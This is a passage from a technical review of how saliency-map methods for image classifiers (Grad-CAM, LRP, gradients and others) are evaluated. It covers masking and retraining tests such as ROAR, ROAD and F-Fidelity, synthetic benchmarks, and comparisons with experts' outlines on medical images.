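The gradient scored worst in both tests. AttnLRP, which also passes relevance through the computation of the attention weights, scored best in both. The other LRP variants also did well, so LRP's advantage over the gradient doesn't depend on that extension.

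Grad-CAM isn't in this table, but Schinagl and colleagues tested it on the same type of network, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They averaged each score over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. Average drop, in the last column, is the percentage fall in confidence from multiplying the image by the map, which leaves only the map's bright regions visible.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
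|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5% |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% |

Grad-CAM came last on every faithfulness score, by a wide margin on deletion. It was also last on ViT-B/32, a version with larger patches, where its deletion score was 0.234 and the next worst was 0.202. The coarseness of its maps can't be the main reason, since several of the better methods also use one value per patch. Grad-CAM's good reputation on convolutional networks doesn't carry over to transformers by default, though another way of adapting it might do better.

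The ranking of the better methods depends on whether they are scored on deletion or insertion. AHA, Schinagl and colleagues' own method, has the best deletion score in the table. TIS, which like ViT-CX masks or removes tokens and observes the output, has the best insertion score. On ViT-B/32, AHA again ranked first on deletion but fourth of nine on insertion.

MDA and AHA optimize for the test itself. MDA searches for an order of patches that scores well on each image. AHA is a second network that Schinagl and colleagues trained to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. During training, they had it rank regions of at least 8 by 8 pixels, because with single pixels it could have learned to exploit fine patterns that disrupt the particular classifier. The precaution was sensible, but if a network can learn to lower the deletion score with patterns unrelated to the dog, a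 saliency method can do so by accident, as the grid-like gradient maps did on ResNet-18.

### The effect of confidence

Many of these scores use the class probability, and how far it falls for a given change in the logit depends on where it starts. Suppose there are only two classes, and deleting a dog's ears lowers the "dog" logit by 2 in each of two photos. In the first photo, the logit starts 8 above that of the other class, so the probability drops from 99.97% to 99.75%. In the second, it starts 1 above, so the probability drops from 73% to 27%. The ears contributed equally to the "dog" logit in both photos, but the second counts over 200 times as much in an average of the drops. Photos on which the classifier was nearly undecided can therefore dominate the result.

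Schinagl and colleagues report scores for both the predicted class and the true class, and these show a related effect. The two classes differ only for misclassified images, where the true class usually starts with a low probability. Every method's deletion and insertion scores are lower for the true class, which looks better for deletion but worse for insertion. Grad-CAM's deletion score falls from 0.286 to 0.269 and its insertion score from 0.498 to 0.464. Much of this change probably comes from the lower starting probability and has little to do with how well the maps rank the pixels.

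Using logits avoids the flat ends of the softmax, but images and networks with large logits then have more influence on the scores. So the gradient's scores of 10.96 on VGG-16 and 5.91 on ResNet-50 don't mean that its maps are better on ResNet-50.

Masking scores also depend on how well the network is trained. Samek and colleagues tracked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photos, and found that the AOPC of its heatmaps rose along with its accuracy. They proposed using AOPC to judge a network without labelled test images. The heatmaps may have improved, since a barely trained network has learned little for them to show. But a more accurate network is usually also more confident, so its class score can fall further when pixels are masked. Masking scores are safest for comparing methods on the same network, images and class.

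### Broad and narrow maps

Deletion removes the same number of pixels for every method at each step. Average drop doesn't. With $Y_m$ for the class probability of image $m$ and $O_m$ for its probability after multiplication by the map, the usual formula is

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\max(0,\, Y_m - O_m)}{Y_m}$$

where $M$ is the number of images. An image whose probability rises counts as zero. Here are the results for the four-pixel network, with the score in place of a probability and each map divided by its largest value:

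| Map | Scaled map | Masked image | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, positive part | 1, 0, 0, 0.22 | 3, 0, 0, 0.44 | 4.72 | 5.6% |
| Absolute gradient | 1, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3, 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 4.67 | 6.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 3, 1, 0, 0.5 | 4.25 | 15% |
| Grad-CAM, squared | 1, 1, 0.06, 0.06 | 3, 1, 0, 0.13 | 4.06 | 19% |
| Same value everywhere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 5 | 0% |

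A map with the same value everywhere gets the best result because it leaves the image unchanged. Squaring the Grad-CAM map makes its result worse, even though the pixel order, and therefore the deletion curve, stays the same.

This probably explains why MDA's rank on ViT-B/16 differed so much between deletion and average drop. Of the nine methods, counting AHA without its optional refinement, MDA was third on deletion and eighth on average drop, while ViT-CX was seventh on deletion and second on average drop. MDA ordered the patches well, but its values may fall off so steeply that most of the image goes dark.

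The comparison of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on hand signs was biased towards broad maps in the same way. Keeping the same number of pixels for both methods would have separated the effect of the region's location from the effect of its size.

Narrow maps don't always do well in tests that control for size, either. *Playing the Network Backward* adds a temperature setting to LRP-αβ. Lower temperatures send more of the relevance along the strongest routes through the network. On VGG-16, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 and using a smaller ε raised the share of the map inside the object's outline from 62% to 69%, but worsened the pixel score from 9.49 to 9.64 and the patch score from 5.18 to 5.63. At a temperature of 0.8, both scores were slightly better than at 1, at 9.07 and 5.12. Moderate sharpening seems to have removed noise, while stronger sharpening seems to have also removed regions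 that the network was using.

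## Masking tests that keep altered images familiar to the model

A drop in the class score may mean that masking removed evidence for the class, or only that the altered image is out of distribution. Ordinary training doesn't include photos with grey holes, so the classifier hasn't learned how to respond to them.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photos altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the photos, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

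In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) set 10% of the pixels in CIFAR-100 images (tiny photos from 100 classes) to zero, and a ResNet's accuracy fell from 73.23% to 41.81%. A saliency method that scatters its top pixels over the image could therefore get a good deletion score from the pattern of zeroed pixels alone.

### Retraining after every removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

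1. Train a classifier and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the map.

They did this for five amounts of removal, from 10% to 90%, and trained five networks each time. The photos came from ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). The controls were a random ranking and an edge detector. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. The study did not test Grad-CAM or LRP.

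One likely reason for the poor results is that neighbouring pixels look alike. Removing 90% of a 224 by 224 image leaves about 5,000 pixels, as many as in a 71 by 71 thumbnail, and a network can learn to classify images from those. If a gradient map has its highest values at isolated pixels, the pixels beside them contain nearly the same information, so deleting the top pixels removes little of it even if the map has found the right object.

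Two methods did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse than a single gradient. For a gradient $g$ that varies with the noise,

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

so what the two successful methods share is the variance. Squares also can't cancel each other, which probably makes these maps smoother, and smooth maps have an advantage in ROAR.

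### A different model for every map

The retrained network isn't the one that produced the map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

If a classifier recognizes dogs only by the lawn they stand on, a faithful map marks the lawn. A new network trained on photos with the lawn removed learns to recognize the dogs themselves. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

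The opposite error is also possible. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two pixels that are each randomly 0 or 1, where the correct label is the value of the first. A map that always marks the first pixel gets the best possible ROAR score, because the second pixel is unrelated to the label. The map would get this score whichever pixel the model relied on, so it needs no information about the model.

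Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 numbers per example:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four of the sixteen numbers depend on $z$. The researchers ranked the other twelve first, as the worst possible map would. The accuracy of a linear model fell quickly as they removed those twelve without retraining it. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until they reached the four informative numbers. They count this as a success for ROAR.

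However, the original model did use the twelve. All 16 numbers contain the same disturbance $\eta$, and a least-squares model generally gives the twelve some weight because they help to cancel it. Removing them changed the model's output because it was using them. ROAR correctly showed that a model can learn the label without the twelve, but it doesn't test whether this model used them.

Harshay Shah, Prateek Jain and Praneeth Netrapalli introduced a different comparison, DiffROAR, in 2021. They trained one network on images that keep only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that keep only the lowest-ranked, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A good ranking should give a clearly positive difference. For the input gradients of ordinarily trained networks, the difference was often near zero or negative, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were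 about as useful as those with the largest. Gradients did much better when they came from networks trained to resist adversarial changes, tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. This is further evidence against reading a plain gradient map as a ranking of useful pixels, although this test also depends on what new networks can learn.

### When the hole reveals the class

Retraining causes another problem, which Yao Rong and colleagues described in 2022. Suppose the task is to tell circles from squares. A perfect map marks the shape, so ROAR paints the shape grey, which leaves a grey circle or a grey square. The new network can still identify the class from the outline of the grey area, so its accuracy stays at 100% and the perfect map gets the worst possible score.

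Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, express the leak as the mutual information between the class $C$ and the mask $M$:

$$I(C; M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

Here $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about the mask, and $H(M \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. If circles and squares are equally common, and all circles leave one hole and all squares another, $H(M)$ is 1 bit and $H(M \mid C)$ is 0. The mask then contains 1 bit of information about the class, which is enough to identify it. If the experimenter chooses the mask at random, knowing the class doesn't help to predict the mask, so the two terms are equal and the mask contains no information about the class.

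Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD (remove and debias), makes removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise, because a perfectly smooth patch would be easy to spot. For example, if pixel 2 in the row $(3, 1, 0, 2)$ is missing, a simple average of its neighbours gives 1.5. They argued that this fill makes retraining unnecessary, so the test also takes much less computation.

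Interpolation works best for isolated pixels. When a dog's whole head is removed, the fill is a large smear that is still easy to recognize as a fill. ROAD may therefore hide the removal of top-ranked pixels better for a scattered gradient map than for a Grad-CAM map, whose top pixels cluster together.

### Smooth maps have an advantage

Song and colleagues compared two rankings that know nothing about the model. One removes random single pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. On CUB-200, a set of photos of 200 bird species, the retrained networks had these accuracies:

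| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Under ROAR, the rectangle scores much better than random pixels, although it is just as arbitrary. A method with blob-shaped maps can therefore beat the usual random-pixel control without finding anything the classifier uses. A fair comparison of methods would need a random control with the same shape as each map.

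Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several methods, or replaced each value with the largest one nearby, and repeated the test on CUB-200, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photos of house numbers). Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD. Using the largest nearby value lowered it in 74 comparisons for ROAR and 76 for ROAD. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, perhaps because its maps are already smooth.

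Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a map without access to the model can't add information about the model. They conclude that a better ROAR score isn't in itself evidence of a more informative map. This is right, but blurring can make a map more useful by bringing out information it already contains. In the composite images of Rao and colleagues, blurring made positive and negative specks cancel, showing which photo belonged to the class. So some of the improvement in the 81 comparisons may be genuine. The result for random rectangles is stronger evidence of a bias, since the rectangles had no information to bring out.

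This caveat applies to Grad-CAM's good ROAR scores. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested a small VGG network on CIFAR-10, and Grad-CAM was among the methods that clearly beat the rest. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found much the same on that dataset. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, while Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method, InputIBA. Smoothing the InputIBA maps eliminated the difference between InputIBA and Grad-CAM.

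### Fine-tuning on random masks

Zheng and colleagues' F-Fidelity test avoids the leak by choosing the training masks at random, without using any saliency map. It fine-tunes the trained classifier on images with up to 10% of the pixels removed, then uses that same network to evaluate every saliency method. On CIFAR-100 with 10% of the pixels removed, the fine-tuned network was 72.97% accurate, while the original's accuracy fell to 41.81%.

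The test removes a random half of the top-ranked part of the image, but never more than 10% of the whole image. In a 64 by 64 image (4,096 pixels), a map's top 40% is 1,638 pixels and half of that is 819, so the limit reduces the removal to 409. The first score, FFid+, is the share of images classified correctly before the removal minus the share afterwards, and should be high. FFid− is the same difference when the test removes from the low-ranked part, and should be low. Both scores are averages over 50 random removals and many sizes of the top-ranked part.

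In the comparison of Grad-CAM with the gradient, Grad-CAM did better on both scores:

| Images | Score | Grad-CAM | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | FFid+ (higher is better) | 0.229 | 0.202 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FFid− (lower is better) | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| ImageNet | FFid+ (higher is better) | 0.112 | 0.067 |
| ImageNet | FFid− (lower is better) | 0.0046 | 0.0091 |

The ImageNet figures come from only 500 photos, so the difference in FFid+ corresponds to about 23 photos and the difference in FFid− to about two. The network had also been fine-tuned on those photos and their labels, as part of a set of 5,000. Zheng and colleagues say this network is suitable only for comparing maps within that set. The Tiny-ImageNet results, from smaller images and separate test data, give firmer support for Grad-CAM.

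The altered images also differ from the masked images used in training. If the training masks are scattered pixels, a typical region of a training image loses at most about 10% of its pixels. In the test, when the top-ranked part covers 20% of the image, that part loses half of its pixels. For Grad-CAM, all the removed pixels are then in one dense cluster, which hardly ever occurs in training.

Zheng and colleagues checked F-Fidelity and ROAR by adding increasing amounts of noise to a set of maps and testing whether the scores ranked the maps by noise level. When the top-ranked pixels are removed, a correlation of −1 means the order is perfect. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, F-Fidelity reached −0.60, while ROAR got 0.99, an almost exact reversal of the correct order. On Tiny-ImageNet, F-Fidelity recovered the order perfectly and ROAR got 0.63. A simple bias towards smooth maps doesn't easily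 explain ROAR's results, because the noisier maps did better. Leakage through the mask may be part of the explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

### One patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues went further in matching the training images to the test images. To compute their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), they divide each image into 16 square patches and remove only one at a time. Before testing, they fine-tune the classifier for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, with one randomly chosen patch replaced by the average colour in half of the images. The test compares the intact image with each of the 16 versions that lack a patch, so the proportions of intact and altered images are the same as in training. Because the patches are chosen at random during training, the choice of patch can't leak information about the class.

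For each image, they add up the map's values within every patch and compute the rank correlation with the drops in the logit:

$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\left(\Big\langle \sum_{i \in p_m} R_i(x_n) \Big\rangle_{m},\; \Big\langle f_t(x_n) - f_t\big(x_n^{p_m}\big) \Big\rangle_{m}\right)$$

Here $x_n^{p_m}$ is image $n$ without patch $p_m$, $R_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $f_t$ is the logit of the target class, and $r$ is the Spearman correlation over the 16 patches. A score of 1 means the map ranks the patches correctly for every image.

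The fine-tuned ResNet-50 also differs from the original, but only slightly. Its accuracy on intact photos rose from 76.12% to 76.92%, and its probabilities for the target class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. With the most damaging patch missing from each photo, its accuracy was 53.97%, against 41.94% for the original network. The difference of 12 percentage points is roughly how much the unfamiliar look of the hole had lowered the original network's accuracy.

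On all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, some of the methods scored as follows. The first column uses the original ResNet-50 and the others the fine-tuned one:

| Method | Original network | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, uniform baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 | |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.111 |
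| Gradient | | | 0.127 |
| Input×gradient | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.103 |

The gradient map, which already consists of absolute values, scored 0.183 on the original network. Grad-CAM clearly led on that network. After the fine-tuning, it fell behind one version of integrated gradients but still scored nearly twice as high as the gradient map. So part of Grad-CAM's lead in earlier occlusion tests probably came from how a classifier reacts to strange patches.

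All of these correlations are low. For 16 patches, the correlation of a random ranking varies from image to image with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so a score of 0.24 on a single photo can't be distinguished from chance. The average over 50,000 photos is certainly above chance, but a developer usually looks at one photo. BagNet-33 got 0.797 on the same test, so the test itself doesn't explain the low scores. This network scores small pieces of the image separately and averages the results, so its map shows the actual scores that were averaged.

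**Signed and absolute values.** Taking absolute values roughly halved the score of integrated gradients but raised that of input×gradient. Absolute values can lower the score by ranking patches wrongly. For example, if the network is linear and one patch contains the values 3 and −3 and another contains 2 and 0, removing the first leaves the logit unchanged and removing the second lowers it by 2. The signed sums, 0 and 2, rank the patches correctly, but the absolute sums, 6 and 2, reverse the order.

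Earlier work favoured absolute values, and Hesse and colleagues traced the conflict to tests that remove one region after another without updating the map. In such a test, integrated gradients scored 0.162 with signed values and 0.264 with absolute values. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after each removal, the signed versions of input×gradient and integrated gradients performed best. A sign that is right for the intact image can be wrong after half of the image is removed. In the four-pixel network, for example, pixel 2 lowered the score only while pixel 1 was present.

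The methods' ranking was stable when Hesse and colleagues changed the fill to noise or blur (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96) or changed the number of patches. But the scores depended heavily on patch size. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, and with 4, Grad-CAM and its relatives did slightly better than usual. With 16 patches, each is 56 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, so IDSDS can't test the fine detail in a pixel map. Since it removes only one patch, it also misses evidence that is present twice, such as a dog's head and body.

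Scores were also generally higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lower on deeper ResNets. Removing batch normalization from ResNet-50 raised scores for every method tested, which fits Rao and colleagues' suspicion that batch normalization hides class evidence in pixel maps.

Only Hesse and colleagues tested LRP, using a version adapted to attention layers on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where it tied for first place with integrated gradients. Neither they nor Hooker, Song, Zheng and their colleagues tested LRP on convolutional networks, so these experiments don't confirm its lead on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in the ordinary masking tests.

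### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A convolution needs a number at every position, and a pixel set to zero usually still has a colour. A vision transformer combines its patch tokens in a weighted average, so setting a token's weight to zero removes its patch. If three patches have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first and rescaling the others gives 0.6 and 0.4. This method doesn't need a replacement colour for the missing patch, and the network doesn't need retraining.

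Poolpol and colleagues used this as one of four ways to delete patches in their breast MRI study, where black patches had made Grad-CAM look little better than a random order. Their transformer sorted scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and they tested seven kinds of saliency map on 116 scans. Five of the seven used gradients of the class score. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better, for three of those five and a random order:

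| Order of deletion | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When removed patches were filled with black, HiResCAM ranked patches no better than a random order, but with attention masking it did much better. The black and white fills were far outside the scans' range of brightness, and Poolpol and colleagues suspect that this disrupted the network whichever patches they removed. Removing patches in random order did much less damage when the fill was the darkest value from the same scan, which is more natural.

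Attention masking still doesn't fully answer the original objection. A transformer trained only on complete images hasn't learned to classify an image from a tenth of its patches. The high score of the random order suggests that this network handled missing patches fairly well, but the last part of each curve still comes from unusual inputs.

Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three classes to compare them fairly with attention maps that don't depend on a class. With the averaged maps, Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512, while HiResCAM's barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. Much of Grad-CAM's success therefore seems to come from the difference between classes, but the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, which could have contributed to the worse score.

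The length of the deletion curve can also affect the comparison. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied at 0.336 over the whole curve, but the rollout method was slightly ahead over the first 30% of the deletions, at 0.110 against 0.117. Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion, at 0.637 against 0.621. The confidence intervals overlap in all three cases, so the results from 116 scans don't show which method is better. Poolpol and colleagues note that the size of the removed regions and the choice between the predicted and the true class can also affect such a test, but they didn't vary either one.

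## Images whose decisive region is known or marked by experts

A masking test infers the important region from how the network's output changes when the image is altered, but that change also depends on the fill, the patch size and the order of removal. Some researchers instead define the correct region in advance, either by building images in which only one part predicts the label or by asking experts to outline the part that matters in real images.

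### Rendered scenes and removable parts

CLEVR-XAI, which Leila Arras and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests a network that answers questions about rendered scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders. If a question asks for the colour of the small sphere, the sphere's pixels are the right region. One score is the share of the map's value that lies on the right object, and another is the share of the top-ranked pixels that do. LRP did better than integrated gradients and input×gradient. (The benchmark comes partly from the group that developed LRP.)

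FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) consists of rendered birds whose species differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. The experimenter can render a bird without its beak, which leaves background where the beak was instead of a grey hole. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes the three main FunnyBirds scores. Completeness measures how well a map captures the parts the network needs. Correctness is the correlation between the importance a map gives each part and the change in the output when that part is missing. Contrastivity measures whether the map moves to the right parts when the target class changes.

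Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, report these scores for a ResNet-50 on 500 images of 50 species. Higher is better:

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| IIA, a relative of integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
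| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Grad-CAM came second to last on every score. It fell furthest behind on contrastivity, where Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did much better. Like Grad-CAM, both add up weighted feature maps, so the difference probably comes from the weights.

The comparison includes neither the gradient nor plain LRP. ConEx multiplies LRP-ε maps by maps of visual concepts, but its scores can't be treated as LRP's. When Elisha and colleagues replaced LRP with Grad-CAM inside ConEx, its insertion score on ImageNet fell only from 59.21 to 58.68, so most of the result seems to come from the concepts. On FunnyBirds, they also gave ConEx the five bird parts as its concepts, and the test is scored on those same parts.

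### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, compared the gradient with LRP on medical images. They took brain MRI slices and left those in one class unchanged as "no lesion". For the other class, they added two round lesions, each 10 pixels across, by multiplying the slice by a lesion map. A second dataset had identical lesions on Perlin noise, a cloudy artificial texture, cut to the shape of a brain. For each dataset, they trained a small VGG-style network with eight convolutional layers three times and kept the best one. Average accuracy was 94.21% on the MRI slices and 98.27% on the noise.

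They tested eight methods on 200 images with lesions. These included the gradient, LRP-0 and LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = −1, but not Grad-CAM. One of their scores was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random lesion pixel has a higher value than a random healthy one. This score is misleadingly high when the target is small. Each image has two lesions, which together cover about 157 of its 26,880 pixels. A map that ranks 5% of the healthy pixels above every lesion pixel, and the rest below, scores 0.95 even though its top 1,300 pixels contain no lesion.

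Budding and colleagues therefore put more trust in two other scores. The first, average precision, summarizes the share of marked pixels that belong to lesions across marking thresholds. The second is the precision at a threshold that leaves 99% of the healthy pixels unmarked. On both scores, the gradient did relatively well with either background, while LRP-0 did well on the MRI slices and less well on the noise.

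This is one of the few tests where the plain gradient does well. The network is much shallower than a ResNet-50, so its gradients are probably less noisy, and the difference between the two classes is close to a small change in brightness inside a lesion. LRP-0 multiplies the gradient by the image, which carries the light and dark patches of the background into the map. That may have made LRP-0 do worse on the noise backgrounds, but it doesn't explain why the same multiplication did no harm on the MRI slices.

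In scans without lesions, the gradient and LRP-0 sometimes marked lesions that didn't exist, mostly on the MRI background. One likely cause is that each map has its own colour scale. A doctor who looked only at the heatmap could mistake a healthy scan for a diseased one. The scores exclude scans without lesions because these have no correct region to compare the maps with.

### Small shapes on crowded pictures

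Domeniconi and colleagues made artificial images to test the masking scores themselves. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles, with random colours, sizes, angles and positions, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds did not appear in training. A ResNet-18, a VGG-11, a Swin-Tiny transformer and a ConvNeXt-Tiny each reached about 99% accuracy.

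They measured the quality of a map $L$ by its cosine similarity to the true shape $L_{GT}$:

$$\text{sim}(L, L_{GT}) = \frac{L \cdot L_{GT}}{\lVert L\rVert\,\lVert L_{GT}\rVert}$$

If the shape covers 1% of the image, an even map scores 0.1 and a map that marks exactly the shape scores 1. A map that marks half of the shape and nothing else scores 0.71.

They then checked how well each masking score agreed with this similarity for ten methods, including Grad-CAM++ and input×gradient. Average drop had the worst agreement, both here and on FunnyBirds. It also gave a good score to a nonsense map with the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. ROAD, computed here with both orders of removal, gave that map a low score.

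The best agreement came from the study's own score, ARCC, which is the harmonic mean of three scores. One is ROAD, another rewards maps that cover little of the image, and the third rewards maps that stay the same when recomputed on the image masked by the map. Unlike ROAD, ARCC depends on the size of a map's values as well as their order. Taking the eighth root of every value in a Grad-CAM++ map made the map much broader and lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63, but ROAD stayed at 0.71.

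However, ARCC rewards small maps, so small shapes favour it, and its advantage over ROAD largely disappeared on FunnyBirds. The result is stronger evidence against average drop than for ARCC.

Domeniconi and colleagues give ARCC values for 1,000 ImageNet photos but don't rank the methods on the shapes. They applied the CAM methods at the end of the shallowest stage. On ResNet-18, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.37 and input×gradient 0.23, but on VGG-11 Grad-CAM++ scored 0.22 and input×gradient 0.33. These figures are weak evidence of how either method performs in ordinary use, because the scores varied widely from photo to photo and Grad-CAM++ normally uses a much deeper layer.

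### What predicts the label and what the network uses

Domeniconi and colleagues argue that if the background doesn't predict the class and the network is about 99% accurate, we can reasonably assume that the network decides by the shape. Such accuracy rules out a network that relies on the background alone, but it doesn't show that the network uses the whole shape or ignores everything around it.

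A network can classify an image correctly without using all the evidence the designer put in it. Every brain scan with lesions had two, so a network that detected only one could be just as accurate. A faithful saliency map of that network would leave the other lesion blank and score lower on precision or coverage. Similarly, a network can tell a triangle from a circle by a single corner.

The network can also use pixels outside the marked region. Suppose a lesion dims the tissue by 30%. In a scan with a tissue brightness of 1, the lesion has a brightness of 0.7, but in a darker scan, healthy tissue may have a brightness of 0.7 too. The network can tell them apart only by comparing the spot with its surroundings. The surroundings alone don't predict the label, but painting over them would change the score, so a faithful map should mark them. The linear model in Hooker and colleagues' artificial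 data used its twelve uninformative numbers for much the same reason. Similarly, to recognize an empty circle, the network has to use the pixels inside the outline, where the background shows through.

There are two ways to establish which regions a network uses. One is to restrict the network, as in DiFull, where the other photos in the grid have no connection to the logit. The other is to measure the trained network's response, as FunnyBirds does when it compares a part's importance in the map with the effect of removing that part. Comparing a map with a fixed outline does neither, but it is still useful when the map misses the outline completely, because a network that is 99% accurate on the shapes must be getting its information from somewhere near them.

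### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

With real medical images, nobody controls which features predict the diagnosis. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier trained on these images would learn to rely on the cross. A saliency map that marked the cross would correctly show what the classifier used, but a radiologist would judge the map wrong.

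A saliency map's overlap with an expert's outline therefore measures plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if there is separate reason to believe the network uses the outlined region.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with a human benchmark for locating disease, using several network architectures and two measures of localization. Grad-CAM generally did best, ahead of methods such as Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients, but all seven did significantly worse than the human benchmark.

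The gap between Grad-CAM and the human benchmark was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid would cause part of this gap even if the network relied on exactly the right region. Intersection over union, a common overlap score, is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover. If a square nodule 16 pixels wide lies inside a grid cell 32 pixels wide, and the map marks only that cell, the score is just 256/1,024, or 0.25, even though no other cell would be a better choice.

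Grad-CAM also located disease better when the model was more confident. This could mean that the model relied on the diseased area when it was confident, and otherwise on something else or on very little. In that case, some of the maps that located disease poorly still showed correctly what the model used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the saliency method caused the poor localization.

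### Retinal images with a masking test

Combining a comparison with outlines and a masking test on the same images helps to separate the two causes. Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021) did this for two eye diseases in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy in photos of the retina, where it shows up as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. They trained others to detect fluid from active macular degeneration in cross-sectional scans. For each disease they used five ResNet-50s and five Inception v3s, and averaged the maps across the five networks of each type.

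They tested 14 methods, among them the gradient and seven versions of LRP, but not Grad-CAM. For 81 photos and 52 scans with expert marks, they measured the mismatch between a map $R$ and the marks $S$ by the Dice loss:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i R_i S_i}{\sum_i R_i^2 + \sum_i S_i^2}$$

The score is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Before the comparison, the researchers enlarged the bright areas of each method's maps by the amount that best matched the experts' marks. The results therefore show how well each method could do when adjusted using those marks, which aren't available for a new patient.

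For the masking test, they replaced patches with random noise, most relevant first, and compared the fall in the "diseased" output with the fall for a random order. They ran the same test with the experts' marks in place of a saliency map. These are the ranks of some of the methods, out of 14 for overlap and out of 15 for masking, where the experts' marks are included:

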